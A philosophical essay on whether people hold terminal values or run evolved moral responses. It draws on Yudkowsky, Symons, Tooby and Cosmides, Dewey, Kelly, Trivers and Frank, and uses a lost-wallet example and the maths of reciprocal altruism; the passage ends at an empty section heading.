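# Do human beings have terminal values, or do they execute evolved moral responses?

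## Terminal values, adaptations and the question in dispute

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something they want because it helps bring about something else. Much of moral philosophy assumes that people have terminal values. So does much work on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people want, because a machine can serve human values only if people have them. An evolutionary account of morality casts doubt on this assumption. On this account, people feel approval, guilt and pride because these responses helped their ancestors reproduce, and judging an act wrong is having one of these responses. Researchers who study learning offer another account, in which people come to care about honesty through reward, much as they come to like coffee.

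All three accounts try to explain the same ordinary conduct. The dispute between them can seem trivial or already settled if we switch between meanings of "terminal value" or confuse what a trait evolved for with what it does now. We need to clear up both confusions before we can use evidence to judge the accounts.

### Asking "what for?"

A student sets an alarm for half past six to catch the early bus to a lecture. The student attends the lecture to pass the course, and wants to pass the course to qualify as a nurse, partly to earn a living and partly so that sick people suffer less. If asked why they want sick people to suffer less, the student may have nothing to add. Teaching notes from Lander University recommend finding out what one takes to be good in itself by asking "why?" until the only answers left are nonsense. Everything earlier in the chain has instrumental value for the student,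 and whatever the chain ends in has terminal value. Whether every chain must end somewhere is a separate question, on which the regress argument for terminal values depends.

Philosophers more often write "intrinsic value" for what is valuable "in itself" or "for its own sake", phrases that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* lists as alternatives. The two phrases don't always apply to the same things. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, keep "intrinsic" for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties, and call a thing's value "final" if the thing is valuable as an end. For example, a daughter may treasure her father's watch for its own sake because he wore it, but his having worn it is not an internal property of the watch. Terminal value corresponds to "final" value in this distinction. Saying that someone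 values honesty terminally describes what that person wants, and leaves open whether honesty would be worth anything if nobody wanted it.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, gives a useful example for telling the two kinds apart. A man wants to give his sister penicillin, and he wants her to live. English uses "want" for both, but if he becomes convinced that penicillin will kill her, he will fight to keep it away from her and still want her to live. His wish to give her penicillin is instrumental because it depends on his beliefs about what the drug will do, while his wish that she live is terminal. Other values can still outweigh a terminal one. If saving her would somehow destroy the Earth, he would let her die and grieve, and he would still have wanted her life for its own sake.

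Yudkowsky then gives the distinction a mathematical form using a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. The agent rates each action by its expected utility:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

Suppose the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and that she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. Giving the drug then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has 0.3, so the brother gives it. His terminal values are the utilities assigned to the outcomes, and penicillin itself is assigned none. Instrumental value enters only when an agent plans in steps and needs to know which intermediate states usually lead where, and even then it is a shortcut that the agent drops when it stops working. Getting into the car is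 useful for reaching the shop, but no one would wreck the car to get into it.

This is what terminal values would look like in their tidiest form. It is not evidence that people have values this tidy, and Yudkowsky does not present it as such. He thinks the human mind keeps track of its ends and means rather messily, and that people do not know their own values and can recover them only through error-prone investigation.

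### Three meanings of "having terminal values"

On a demanding reading, based on the idea of a utility function, having terminal values means having a fixed objective that one's behaviour as a whole optimises. A person with such an objective pursues the same outcomes in many different circumstances and finds new means when the old ones fail.

Behaviour can closely resemble the pursuit of a goal without being it. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the essayist Scott Alexander imagines a robot that rolls forward, scans the scene with a camera, and fires a laser wherever the blue in the image passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say that it wants to rid the world of blue. But if a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots at the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. If it is fitted with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots yellow things. Alexander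 even adds a module with human-level intelligence that understands projectors, and the robot goes on shooting as before, because its program contains only the rule about blue pixels. Rewriting the supposed goal to allow for holograms and lenses would just be fitting it to the behaviour after the fact. If anybody had the goal of removing blue things, it was the people who built the robot. The example shows that a simple rule can produce behaviour that looks convincingly purposeful. It cannot show that human beings are like the robot, and they clearly differ from it in one respect, since a person who understood the projector would, at least sometimes, switch it off.

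On a second, much weaker reading, a terminal value is any basic desire, meaning a desire that rests on no further desire. Wanting to hum a tune may qualify. A basic desire need not last, outrank anything, or fit with the person's other desires.

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held view is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this view, the blue-shooting robot has no desire to remove blue, since its beliefs about projectors make no difference to what it shoots at. Other philosophers tie desire to pleasure, to a thing's appearing good, or to the way that reasons for it keep catching one's attention. Timothy Schroeder argues that to desire a thing is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious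 process by which a brain strengthens whatever led to reward. Anyone who accepts Schroeder's theory has already partly accepted that values are a matter of learning, before considering any moral cases.

The phrase can also refer to whatever a person would still endorse after thinking hard about it and about where it came from. A commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* used this sense to argue against Alexander. If asked what he really wanted in some strange new situation, the commenter would say that he had guesses but would rather defer to a smarter version of himself. He thought people's actual values come from their being philosophers. Another commenter worried that values of this kind might be very diverse, because philosophical intuitions vary between people far more than primitive desires do.

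A person could have any one of these without the others. A smoker trying to quit has a basic desire for a cigarette but does not endorse it. Someone converted to vegetarianism by an argument may endorse giving up meat without feeling any desire to avoid it. A miser might arrange his entire life around his savings, which is about as close to a fixed objective as people get, and still wish he cared about something else. Most people presumably have dozens of basic desires, whose order shifts with hunger, company and the time of day, and no fixed objective behind them. So if psychologists find that people's choices are inconsistent, that is evidence against fixed objectives but little evidence against basic desires.

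### What an adaptation is

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors to reproduce. The anthropologist Symons (1990) explains in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation means making claims about its past, its design and its genes. The claim about the past is that ancestors with the trait left more offspring than ancestors with some alternative, and did so because of the trait. The claim about design can often be checked directly. For example, we can see that the lens of the eye is for focusing light on the retina without counting the children of people with good and bad lenses. The claim about genes is that steady selection for a trait uses up the genetic variation in it, so an adaptation usually ends up being one that everyone has.

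An adaptation need not do any good now. Symons therefore separates an adaptation from behaviour that is merely adaptive, meaning behaviour that promotes reproduction today. The human taste for sugar, he writes, is an adaptation "whether or not it is currently adaptive". Behaviour can also be adaptive without being an adaptation. People who step out of the path of a lorry probably have more children than people who do not, but stepping aside relies on older mechanisms for seeing and moving, not on one that evolved to detect lorries.

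The taste for sugar shows the mechanism. For most of human history, calories were scarce and sweetness was a fairly reliable sign of them. People who enjoyed sweet and fatty food ate more of it when they could, and on average left more descendants. Those descendants inherited a receptor on the tongue connected to the brain's reward circuits, but not the reasoning that would justify it. The receptor responds to sugar, the brain registers something good, and the person wants more. Nothing in this loop checks whether the person is short of calories over the longer term, or whether eating more will help them reproduce. A system that tracked reproduction would make lettuce taste delicious after a month of cheeseburgers. Symons suggests that we may learn more about the design of human appetite from the sugar, salt and fat in fast food than from the diet of hunter-gatherers, because fast food works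 on the mechanism under conditions that played no part in shaping it.

People have a taste for sugar because that taste helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. The taste works through taste receptors and the brain's reward system. Biologists call the first explanation ultimate and the second proximate, and both can be true at once.

### Executing adaptations and maximising fitness

In *The Past Explains the Present*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that many of their colleagues had confused the goal of natural selection with the goals of organisms. Reproduction can loosely be called the goal of selection, which favours whatever reproduces best, but it does not follow that organisms have that goal too. Selection acted on past generations and left behind mechanisms that, together with present circumstances, produce behaviour. If the behaviour still promotes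 reproduction, that is because the present resembles the past in the respects that the mechanisms depend on. The usual slogan is that organisms are adaptation executors, not fitness maximisers. An executed adaptation is an evolved response that runs when its trigger appears, whether or not it still has the effect for which selection favoured it.

The opposing view had serious defenders, including the biologist Robin Dunbar, whom Symons quotes. In 1988 Dunbar traced the variety of social strategies within a species to a single underlying rule, perhaps "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Symons replies that no mind could run on such a rule, just as a chess program could not consist of the instruction "win", because something has to work out how. He also points out that most people in industrial societies deliberately have far fewer children than they know they could have.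 Among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa who had only recently encountered tobacco and cannabis, about half the men and a third of the women smoked, with plain damage to their health. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two, and walk home again for enough to smoke over the next twelve hours. Men who smoked heavily had less wealth, and men with less wealth had a harder time finding wives.

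A defender of fitness maximising can say instead that people act as if they were trying to reproduce, within the limits of what they know and the environment they are used to. Tooby and Cosmides accept this as a rule of thumb. Symons objects that it is no longer a hypothesis about the mind, because some machinery in the head must produce any behaviour that promotes reproduction, and "as if" doesn't describe that machinery. His objection seems right. But as Symons acknowledges, few defenders of fitness maximising believed that people consciously strive for descendants, so the evidence from family size and smoking counts most strongly against the literal version of their view.

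People do not pursue fitness, but they may still pursue other things. Tooby and Cosmides allow that some evolved mechanisms are goal-seeking systems, which represent a state of the world and adjust behaviour until it comes about. An adaptation might therefore consist in wanting something for its own sake. The taste for sweetness is already a basic desire in the weak sense above, although no one organises their life around maximising sweetness and many people would be glad to lose the taste for it. Asking whether something is a terminal value or an adaptation thus poses a false choice unless one specifies which kind of terminal value is meant.

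### The lost wallet

This report uses the same example for all the accounts. Someone finds a wallet in the street containing money and the owner's address. Nobody is watching. The finder returns it and feels proud, or keeps it and feels guilty.

With no witnesses, the most obvious instrumental reasons for returning the wallet, praise and the fear of getting caught, are weak. The finder may feel proud afterwards, but that pride need not have been the reason for returning it. Yudkowsky discusses a philosopher who argues that a mother helps her son only for the sake of her own happiness. When asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the way of a lorry, the philosopher replies that she must have attached more importance to that choice. This reply only repeats that she chose it, without identifying the outcome she was trying to bring about. Her own peace of mind could hardly have been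 that outcome, since she died saving him.

There are three possible explanations for why the finder returns the wallet. The first is that the person values honesty and thinks keeping the wallet would be dishonest. The second is that finding someone else's property triggered an evolved response, which human beings have because it benefited their ancestors. The third is that the person learned to care through past rewards, perhaps beginning with a parent's approval, until honesty itself came to feel worth having.

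According to the evolutionary answer, pride and guilt are evolved mechanisms with functions. Sznycer et al. (2017), in *Adaptationism carves emotions at their functional joints*, regard emotions such as pride, shame and anger as systems that generate behaviour and regulate the body, and propose studying them through their evolved design rather than the everyday concept of emotion. The question of why selection would have favoured guilt despite its disadvantages belongs in the full case for this answer.

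More than one of these answers can be true. Evolution could have supplied the rewards, the rewards could have taught the finder to care about honesty, and the finder could now want to be honest for no further reason and approve of being so. The dispute is over what causes the finder's choice when it is made, and what would happen if circumstances changed. If someone offered the finder a pill that removed all guilt about keeping the money, a person who wanted only to avoid guilt would have every reason to take it, while a person who valued honesty would have none, because keeping the wallet would still be dishonest. Even a refusal would not settle the matter, because an evolved or well-trained aversion to cheating might extend to the pill as well.

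## The case that people have terminal values

The oldest argument for terminal values is that anyone who wants anything must want something for its own sake. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, observes that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". In the chain of alarm, bus and lecture, the student wants each thing for the sake of the next, and would have no reason to want any of them if the chain had no last item.

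If people wanted everything only for the sake of something else, their chain of wants would either go on forever, which is hard to believe of a finite mind, or form a circle. For example, a man might work only to pay for his car and need the car only to get to work. If neither attracted him in any other way, he would have no reason to start on either or to mind losing both. In real cases, the person nearly always gets something else he likes, such as the company of colleagues or a full fridge. Still, the argument is about reasons, and a man might keep working and driving for years out of habit without having any.

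Aristotle was looking for a single end, the chief good, but the regress argument doesn't establish one. Even if every chain of reasons ends somewhere, different chains could end in different places. Aristotle himself allows that there may be several final ends. He writes that we choose wealth and flutes for the sake of something else. We choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue both for themselves and because we think they will make us happy, and we choose happiness only for itself. His evidence that we want honour for itself is that we would still choose it if nothing came of it. This is a useful test for terminal values, and the example also shows that a person can want the same thing both terminally and instrumentally.

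In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 book on morals, David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he cannot give a reason for hating pain. He might also say that he needs his health to work, and that he works for money, which buys pleasure, but he cannot give a further reason for wanting pleasure. Hume's explanation is that reason can only tell us what leads to what. If we were indifferent to the results, we would be indifferent to the means as well, so our ultimate ends must come from sentiment. He counts virtue among these ends, as something we desire "without fee and reward" for the immediate satisfaction it gives.

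An evolutionary theorist can accept nearly all of this. Hume traces the sentiments to the "internal frame and constitution of animals", and the theorist can use natural selection to explain how animals came to have that constitution. The regress shows that the questions stop, but not whether they stop at a goal the person pursues or at an automatic response to a trigger.

### Dewey's objection

The philosopher John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) against the idea that we first have our ends and then look for means to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates his point with a woman who is walking to a lake and comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, she has bad balance, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. She decides to stay where she is. Reaching the lake seemed to be the end that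 governed her deliberation, but she gave it up once she learned what getting there would involve and what would happen to her afterwards. Dewey thought it irrational to treat an end as fixed before making such inquiries.

A defender of terminal values could reply that the walker changed her plan but kept her values. She had wanted all along to enjoy the lake and to stay unhurt, and she discovered that she could not do both. Dewey partly agrees. He accepts that deliberation always depends on something the person simply cares about, since otherwise nothing would guide it. But he denies that anything plays that role permanently. A person may question next month what she takes for granted in today's decision, perhaps because of how that decision turned out.

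Dewey's example of a man buying a suit is harder to answer. The man usually cares about durability and price and not much about style, but this suit is for interviews for a job that would pay far more than he earns now. He formed his usual priorities when buying suits for other purposes, so they don't settle how much style should count, and he has to decide while looking at the suits. In deciding, he may come to prize style more than before, and Dewey thinks such changes are common. People often come to admire for its own sake something they first valued for its use, like a finely balanced tool. So even if the man at first values style only as a means to the job, he may come to value it for itself, and then thinking about means will have changed his ends.

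None of this means Dewey must deny that people value things for their own sake. In his chapter on schooling, available as Owl Eyes' *Educational Values*, he says "value" can mean either prizing a thing for its own sake or comparing it with other things. He thinks pupils should at some point enjoy even arithmetic for its own sake, and warns that those who never do will get less out of it as a tool.

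The regress argument still shows that each chain of reasons stops somewhere at any given time. The stopping points can change, and the argument doesn't provide a fixed list of them. It therefore supports the claim that people have terminal values in the weak sense of basic desires, but falls far short of showing that they have a fixed objective.

### Values attached to outcomes

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky treats ends as fixed and means as changeable. He describes someone who wants chocolate and has just pocketed the car keys to drive to the supermarket when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The person no longer has a reason to drive and takes the keys back out, but still wants chocolate as much as ever and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

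We can look for evidence that a person wants an outcome in how they respond to new information. If they want it, they should change their approach when they learn that a different one would work better, and stop when they learn that the outcome has already come about.

Yudkowsky also answers the suspicion that people want only their own satisfaction, which Hume's remark about virtue might seem to invite. A mother who wants to save her son has to imagine him alive, and her imagining is a state of her own mind. But she is imagining her son alive in the world, and she picks the actions she expects to keep him alive. If she cared only about her own mind, she would give high utility to a future in which she pictures him alive, whether or not he is, and a convincing illusion would please her equally. Yudkowsky compares confusing the mental image with the son himself to grinding up a recipe and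 putting it in the cake. The formalism does not show how many people want things outside their own minds, but it does show that the idea of wanting them is coherent.

In another essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky offers an evolutionary explanation of why people want such things as a son's survival or a friend's good opinion for their own sake. He argues that natural selection in effect had a single criterion, reproduction, but left human beings with many terminal values instead of that one. A mind that valued only the spread of its genes seems possible in principle. Yudkowsky points out that such a mind would not need a separate terminal value for food, since it would foresee starving and eat to prevent it, much as people open car doors without valuing open car doors for their own sake.

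Symons held that no mind could run on a rule like "maximize your offspring". He and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to, given how much such a mind would have to know. A hunter who cared only about having descendants could not have worked out from that which berries to eat. Selection could instead produce separate desires for food, sex, company, the safety of children and perhaps fair dealing, which people act on without thinking about reproduction. On this view, evolution explains why people have so many ill-matched values, and gives no reason to think that they are not values.

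The mess Yudkowsky finds in people's values extends to their moral beliefs. He notes that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel much the same to someone who believes both, although the first probably derives from the second.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

So far the utility function has been an assumption. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that we can derive one from a person's preferences, provided that those preferences meet certain conditions. The preferences are between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. In a common modern statement there are four conditions:

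- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as getting B for certain.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, then she also prefers a gamble that gives her A or C to one that gives her B or C with the same odds, whatever C may be.

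If all four hold, there is a utility function U such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility, calculated as in the penicillin case. Her preferences determine U except for its zero point and unit, which we can choose freely, as with a temperature scale.

Suppose someone prefers a holiday by the sea to one in the mountains, and prefers the mountains to a week at home. We give the sea utility 1 and home utility 0. We then offer her a choice between the mountains for certain and a gamble between the sea and home, and vary the odds until she finds the two equally good. If this happens at a 70 per cent chance of the sea, the mountains have utility 0.7. Now we can predict a choice we haven't offered her yet. An even chance of the mountains or home has expected utility 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, so she should find it exactly as good as a 35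 per cent chance of the sea and a 65 per cent chance of home. If she doesn't, she has broken one of the conditions.

One reason to satisfy the conditions is that violating them can lose a person money. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea would pay a penny to exchange his tea for cocoa, another to exchange the cocoa for coffee, and a third to get his tea back. Natural selection would have worked against such preferences only if they actually made people lose resources, and it is doubtful that many of our ancestors met a trader who could exploit their inconsistencies.

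The theorem describes people who meet its conditions but does not show that anyone does. Whether people's moral judgements are that consistent is an empirical question. Even for a perfectly consistent person, U summarises her preferences and need not correspond to anything in her head that causes them. U also does not separate ends from means. If "the sister gets penicillin" is listed as an outcome, it gets a number like any other, even though her brother wants it only for its effects.

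The theory can also be made to fit any behaviour unless we decide what counts as the same outcome before looking at the choices. If we give utility 1 to every future in which Alexander's robot fires at blue pixels and 0 to every other future, the robot maximises utility perfectly. Similarly, we could say that the man with the tea consistently likes tea that he has just bought back. The theorem describes exactly what a person with a fixed objective would be like, but it gives us very little reason to think that people are like that.

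### Goals that evolution produced

The best reply to the evolutionary view is that a goal is still a goal however it came about. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did nothing except execute instructions. Those instructions had it work through possible continuations, score the resulting positions, and play the move with the best prospects, so executing them was how it found winning positions. Human beings may likewise execute adaptations and still have goals. Deep Blue's goal was no less a goal because engineers put it there, just as a woman's love of opera is no less real because a school trip started it.

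The reply does not revive the idea that people maximise their reproduction. Deep Blue's program calculated a score for each position it considered and used the scores to pick moves. Most people's minds do not score options by how many descendants they would produce. The comparison with chess therefore supports attributing to people only the goals that their minds represent and use in choosing what to do.

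The robot that shoots at blue also executes instructions, but those instructions don't include a goal of removing blue. So saying that people execute adaptations leaves open whether a given human behaviour is more like the robot's or the chess computer's. To find out, we have to change the circumstances and see whether people find another way to reach the same result.

Social status seems to be a goal that people pursue by different means in different settings. Our ancestors could see it in faces, hear it in voices and notice who stepped aside for whom. An internet forum may have none of these cues, yet members who have never seen each other's faces will work for years to earn a good name there. They find out what the forum admires, such as careful proofs or quick jokes, and learn to produce it. If the desire for status were just a response to a fixed set of cues, such as how long people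 look at you, it is hard to see why anyone would bother. Someone who leaves school for the army, and later the army for a university, twice gives up one way of earning respect and learns another, which looks far more like what the chess computer does than what the robot does.

It is less clear that people want status for its own sake. They might want it for jobs, money or partners, but that is unlikely to explain why someone posts under a false name and tells nobody. Or they might want the pleasant feeling of being liked, as the theory of Approval Reward proposes, in which people have an inborn reward for others' good opinion. Wanting status and wanting the feeling would lead to different behaviour when people can get admiration without any real standing. Suppose someone discovers that all of their online admirers are automated accounts. If they wanted standing among other people, they have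 lost it and should stop caring what these admirers think, but if they wanted the feeling, they might happily carry on with a flattering chatbot. Probably some people would do one and some the other. The flexible pursuit of status is therefore good evidence that evolution can give people goals, but weaker evidence about which goal it gave them.

### Rules that people follow for their own sake

Status is not a moral value, and much of morality consists of rules. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly contrasts two ways of following a rule. A driver who loves speed stays under 55 miles an hour to avoid a fine. She speeds up if the limit rises to 80, or if she knows a stretch of road has no police. For her the speed limit is an incentivised norm. Rewards, penalties and onlookers matter much less to a person who has internalised a norm. Kelly cites Gavrilets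 and Richerson, who modelled how the capacity to internalise norms might have evolved and who say that following such a norm becomes "an end in itself".

Defining internalised norms as ends in themselves doesn't prove that people have any. But Kelly thinks there is a powerful case that human minds contain a psychological system devoted to norms. It leads people to learn the rules of those around them, follow those rules, and punish people who break them. Everyday life seems to support this, since plenty of people will not drop litter even on an empty beach.

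Kelly also describes this system as largely automatic. An internalised norm motivates a person without practical reasoning, so someone who decides to break it often has to resist an urge to comply. The urge doesn't depend on any further goal of the person's, which makes it terminal in one respect, but it is also close to what we would expect of an executed adaptation. Internalised norms are strong evidence that people do some things for no ulterior reason, but much weaker evidence that they are trying to bring something about.

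Kelly sets out four possible answers to the open question of where the motivation comes from. The norm system may attach each rule to a basic emotion, such as anger or disgust, and draw on its force. It may use a wider range of sources, including desires and young children's strong tendency to imitate others. The emotions may not be basic, in which case the force ultimately comes from simple good or bad feeling. Or the system may have its own kind of motivation. Kelly has suspicions but takes no side, and he suggests that defenders of the last answer could look for similar motives in other animals or try to rule out every other source. Any of these answers is compatible with terminal values. A woman whose refusal to cheat draws its force from disgust may still refuse only because it would be cheating, just as Deep Blue searched for winning positions using parts that had nothing to do with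 chess.

### Aims that people adopt

People also make rules for themselves. Kelly gives the examples of deciding to stop drinking or to write in a journal for half an hour every day, and he suspects that quite different psychological machinery supports such resolutions. Some people adopt much larger aims in this way. We can call an aim a life goal if a person wants it for its own sake and has become strategic about it across their whole life. They try not to drift away from it, they pursue it outside working hours too, and they look for better ways to achieve it, including changing their own habits and character.

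A doctor may care a great deal about saving lives on her ward and never ask whether she could save more by changing jobs or donating part of her salary. Her work may meet her need for respect and interesting problems, and there is nothing wrong with that. If saving lives were her life goal, she would ask, and she might leave the ward as a result.

A life goal can be an ideal to live up to rather than a quantity to increase. Someone who wants above all to be a good father tries to be one from day to day. Achilles wanted to be the bravest of warriors, so he rushed into fights that a man coolly planning for lasting fame would have thought about first. Other people have the less definite goal of doing whatever they would think right after long reflection, and they treat their present opinions as a first guess.

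Life goals grow out of the same needs as everything else people want. A young man may take up helping the poor partly because people he admires approve of it. The aim can arguably become independent of the needs that first made it attractive, so that he keeps to it even when he loses comfort and those same people's approval. He may also be deceiving himself, protecting his belief that he cares about the poor while doing little for them. How he acts when he must choose between helping them and looking helpful is better evidence than what he says. Life goals can also change, though people who have lost one sometimes describe their earlier self as a stranger. For people who have them, life goals are the closest thing to the fixed objective of decision theory, though they differ greatly from one person to the next.

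### The finder's reasons

Suppose the person who finds the wallet wants the owner to have it back. What she does should then depend on what she believes about the owner. If a neighbour tells her the owner has moved, she will ask for the new address. If the owner has died, she may look for the family. If she hears that the local police station loses things, she will take the wallet to the house herself. One aim and some ordinary knowledge will produce all of these actions, so she doesn't need a separate moral response for each case. Something built like the blue-shooting robot would keep delivering wallets to the old address even after being told the owner had moved.

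Or she may have internalised a rule against keeping what belongs to other people. To distinguish this from concern for the owner, we could imagine that he is a millionaire who will never notice the money is gone. Concern for his welfare would then give her little reason to return it, but the rule would still apply. A utility function can represent either motive, because the description of an outcome can include how it came about. It can assign quite different utilities to the owner losing fifty pounds to the wind and losing fifty pounds to her, even though he is equally poorer in both cases.

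If she pictures the owner with his wallet when she decides, then she is trying to bring that about, whether or not she expects to feel proud. The same is true of the mother and her son.

The finder who keeps the money and feels guilty is a harder case for the view that people have terminal values. A defender can say that he values honesty but valued paying his rent more, and that his guilt is like the grief of the brother who lets his sister die to save the Earth. This may be true, but if returning a wallet shows that a person values honesty, and keeping it shows only that he values something else more, then no finder's behavior could count against the view. To test it, we would need to estimate from the finder's other choices how much he values honesty, predict what he will do with the next wallet, and see whether he does it.

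## The case that moral judgement is an executed adaptation

The evolutionary view easily explains the finder who keeps the wallet and feels guilty. Nobody saw him and he will probably never meet the owner, so his guilt does him no good, but an evolved response to wronging someone would come anyway. Defenders of the view extend this explanation to moral judgement in general. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

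1. Natural selection favoured certain social conduct among our ancestors, such as returning favours and punishing cheats.
2. It did so by giving people feelings such as guilt and gratitude, and not by making them calculate the benefits of the conduct.
3. These feelings produce people's moral judgements.
4. So a moral judgement is a response to a trigger, and expresses no fixed objective.

Someone who believes in terminal values can accept the first two premises, since selection may have worked through feelings to make people want certain things for their own sake. In *Morality as Natural History*, Curry (2004) bases a theory of ethics on this possibility. He treats a desire as a kind of adaptation and a value as the goal of an adaptation, so moral values are the goals of our adaptations for cooperation.

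The argument therefore depends most on its final step, the inference from feelings to the absence of a goal. That step needs evidence that people follow the trigger when the trigger and the goal would lead to different judgements. The claim that feelings produce judgements also needs support from psychology, because we could have evolved to feel guilt without guilt being the source of our moral opinions.

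### When returning favours pays

The biologist Robert Trivers explained how selection could favour helping people who are not relatives in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971). In one of his examples, a drowning man has a one in two chance of dying if nobody helps. A passer-by who jumps in has a one in twenty chance of drowning, in which case both men die. The passer-by benefits if the two men later swap places and the favour is returned, because each has then exchanged a one in two chance of death for roughly one in ten.

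But the rescued man would do even better by accepting help and never giving any. Selection can work against such cheats if the people they cheat stop helping them. Losing that help matters only if cheat and victim are likely to meet again, and we can calculate how likely that has to be.

Suppose that helping costs the helper c and gives the other person b, and that after each meeting the two meet again with probability w. At every meeting, each can help the other. One of them is a reciprocator, who helps at the first meeting and afterwards does whatever the partner did last time. A partner who always helps gains b − c at each meeting, and can expect in total:

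(b − c) + w(b − c) + w²(b − c) + ... = (b − c) / (1 − w)

A partner who never helps gets b at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Helping is better if (b − c) / (1 − w) is greater than b, which simplifies to:

w × b > c

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the rule that, for individuals who meet repeatedly to cooperate, the chance of meeting again times the benefit of being helped, b, must exceed the cost of helping, c. Someone who cheats once and then makes amends faces the same comparison, because he saves c today but goes without help worth b at the next meeting, if there is one.

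Suppose help is worth 5 to the recipient and takes 2 from the helper. Helping is the better strategy when the chance of meeting again, multiplied by 5, is more than 2, so the break-even chance is 0.4. If the chance is 0.6, always helping brings a total of (5 − 2) / (1 − 0.6) = 7.5, against 5 for never helping. If the chance is 0.1, always helping brings (5 − 2) / (1 − 0.1), or about 3.3, and never helping still brings 5.

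The calculation assumes a partner who returns favours. In a population where nobody does, the first person to help loses 2, so the condition explains how reciprocity survives once it is common but does much less to explain how it began. Reciprocity is only one route to cooperation. Curry adds care for relatives, coordination for mutual advantage and the peaceful settling of conflicts, and complains that other evolutionary theories of ethics try to fit everything under one or two of these headings.

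### Why selection would use feelings

Trivers thought selection had shaped a set of emotions to regulate the exchange of favours. In his lecture notes *Emotions about People*, Pinker matches these emotions to moves in the repeated game. Liking leads people to help at the first meeting. Gratitude makes them return help, and anger makes them withhold it from a cheat or punish him. Guilt leads a cheat to give something extra in compensation, which may preserve the partnership. Shame arises when others have discovered the cheating, and it leads the cheat to show contrition, which may reduce the punishment.

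In *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor studies how guilt evolved by modelling the behaviour that goes with it rather than the feeling itself. People who expect to feel guilty are less likely to transgress, and those prone to guilt tend to be more altruistic and cooperative. If guilt causes this behaviour, and the behaviour gave our ancestors an advantage, selection should have favoured guilt. But guilt may not be the cause, since a strict upbringing might make people both more cooperative and more prone to guilt.

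Selection would favour feelings over a better ability to calculate partly because w, b and c are hard to estimate, especially when a wish to cheat biases the estimate. Timing also matters, because the gain from cheating comes immediately and the loss comes later, if at all. The economist Robert Frank argues in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that guilt helps by making cheating feel bad now, so that the bad feeling is as immediate as the temptation.

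Frank's main argument is that even perfect calculation would fail in some situations. In his example, Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. Jones could get it back only by going to court, which would cost him $300 in lost earnings. If Jones cares only about money, he will not go, and Smith, knowing this, takes the briefcase. If Smith knows that Jones gets furious when people rob him and will go to court whatever it costs, he leaves it alone. Acting on his anger would lose Jones money, but he will probably never have to, because the anger deters Smith.

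Guilt can help people trust each other, much as anger helps deter people from harming each other. Two people who could each cheat undetected can go into business together only if each believes the other would feel too guilty to cheat. A calculating person can claim to feel guilt, so this works only if guilt is hard to fake. Frank thought that the face and voice partly reveal it, and described experiments in which people predicted better than chance whether someone they had just met would cheat them in a game. But they were often wrong, and a skilled liar can exploit anyone who relies on such signs.

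Curry disagrees with Frank about what this shows. Frank assumed that selection acts on individuals and so should make them fundamentally selfish, so he saw emotions as constraints on self-interest. Curry replies that selection acts on genes, and that selfish genes will sometimes build unselfish people. If Frank is right, an honest trader wants money and guilt stops him from taking it, whereas on Curry's view the trader can also want to deal fairly.

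### Guilt where it no longer pays

A person who decided whether to be honest by calculating what he would gain should become less honest as the chance of meeting the other person again fell from 0.6 to 0.1. If he feels just as guilty about being dishonest when the chance is 0.1, his guilt depends on the wrong he did rather than on what he stood to gain, which is the sign of an executed adaptation.

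Guilt that comes with every partner may have been the best that selection could produce, rather than a defect in the design. Suppose our ancestors met some partners they were likely to see again and others they were not, and could not tell them apart. With the first kind, always helping gained them 2.5 more than never helping (7.5 rather than 5). With the second kind, it lost them about 1.7. If more than 40 per cent of partners were likely to return, people who always helped would have done better overall than people who never did. The guilt still comes in a modern city, where a person can deal with dozens of strangers in a day and meet none of them again.

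This is good evidence that people don't calculate how much honesty will benefit them, but it does little to show that they have no terminal values, because someone who valued honesty for its own sake would also ignore the benefit.

### Telling a goal from a response

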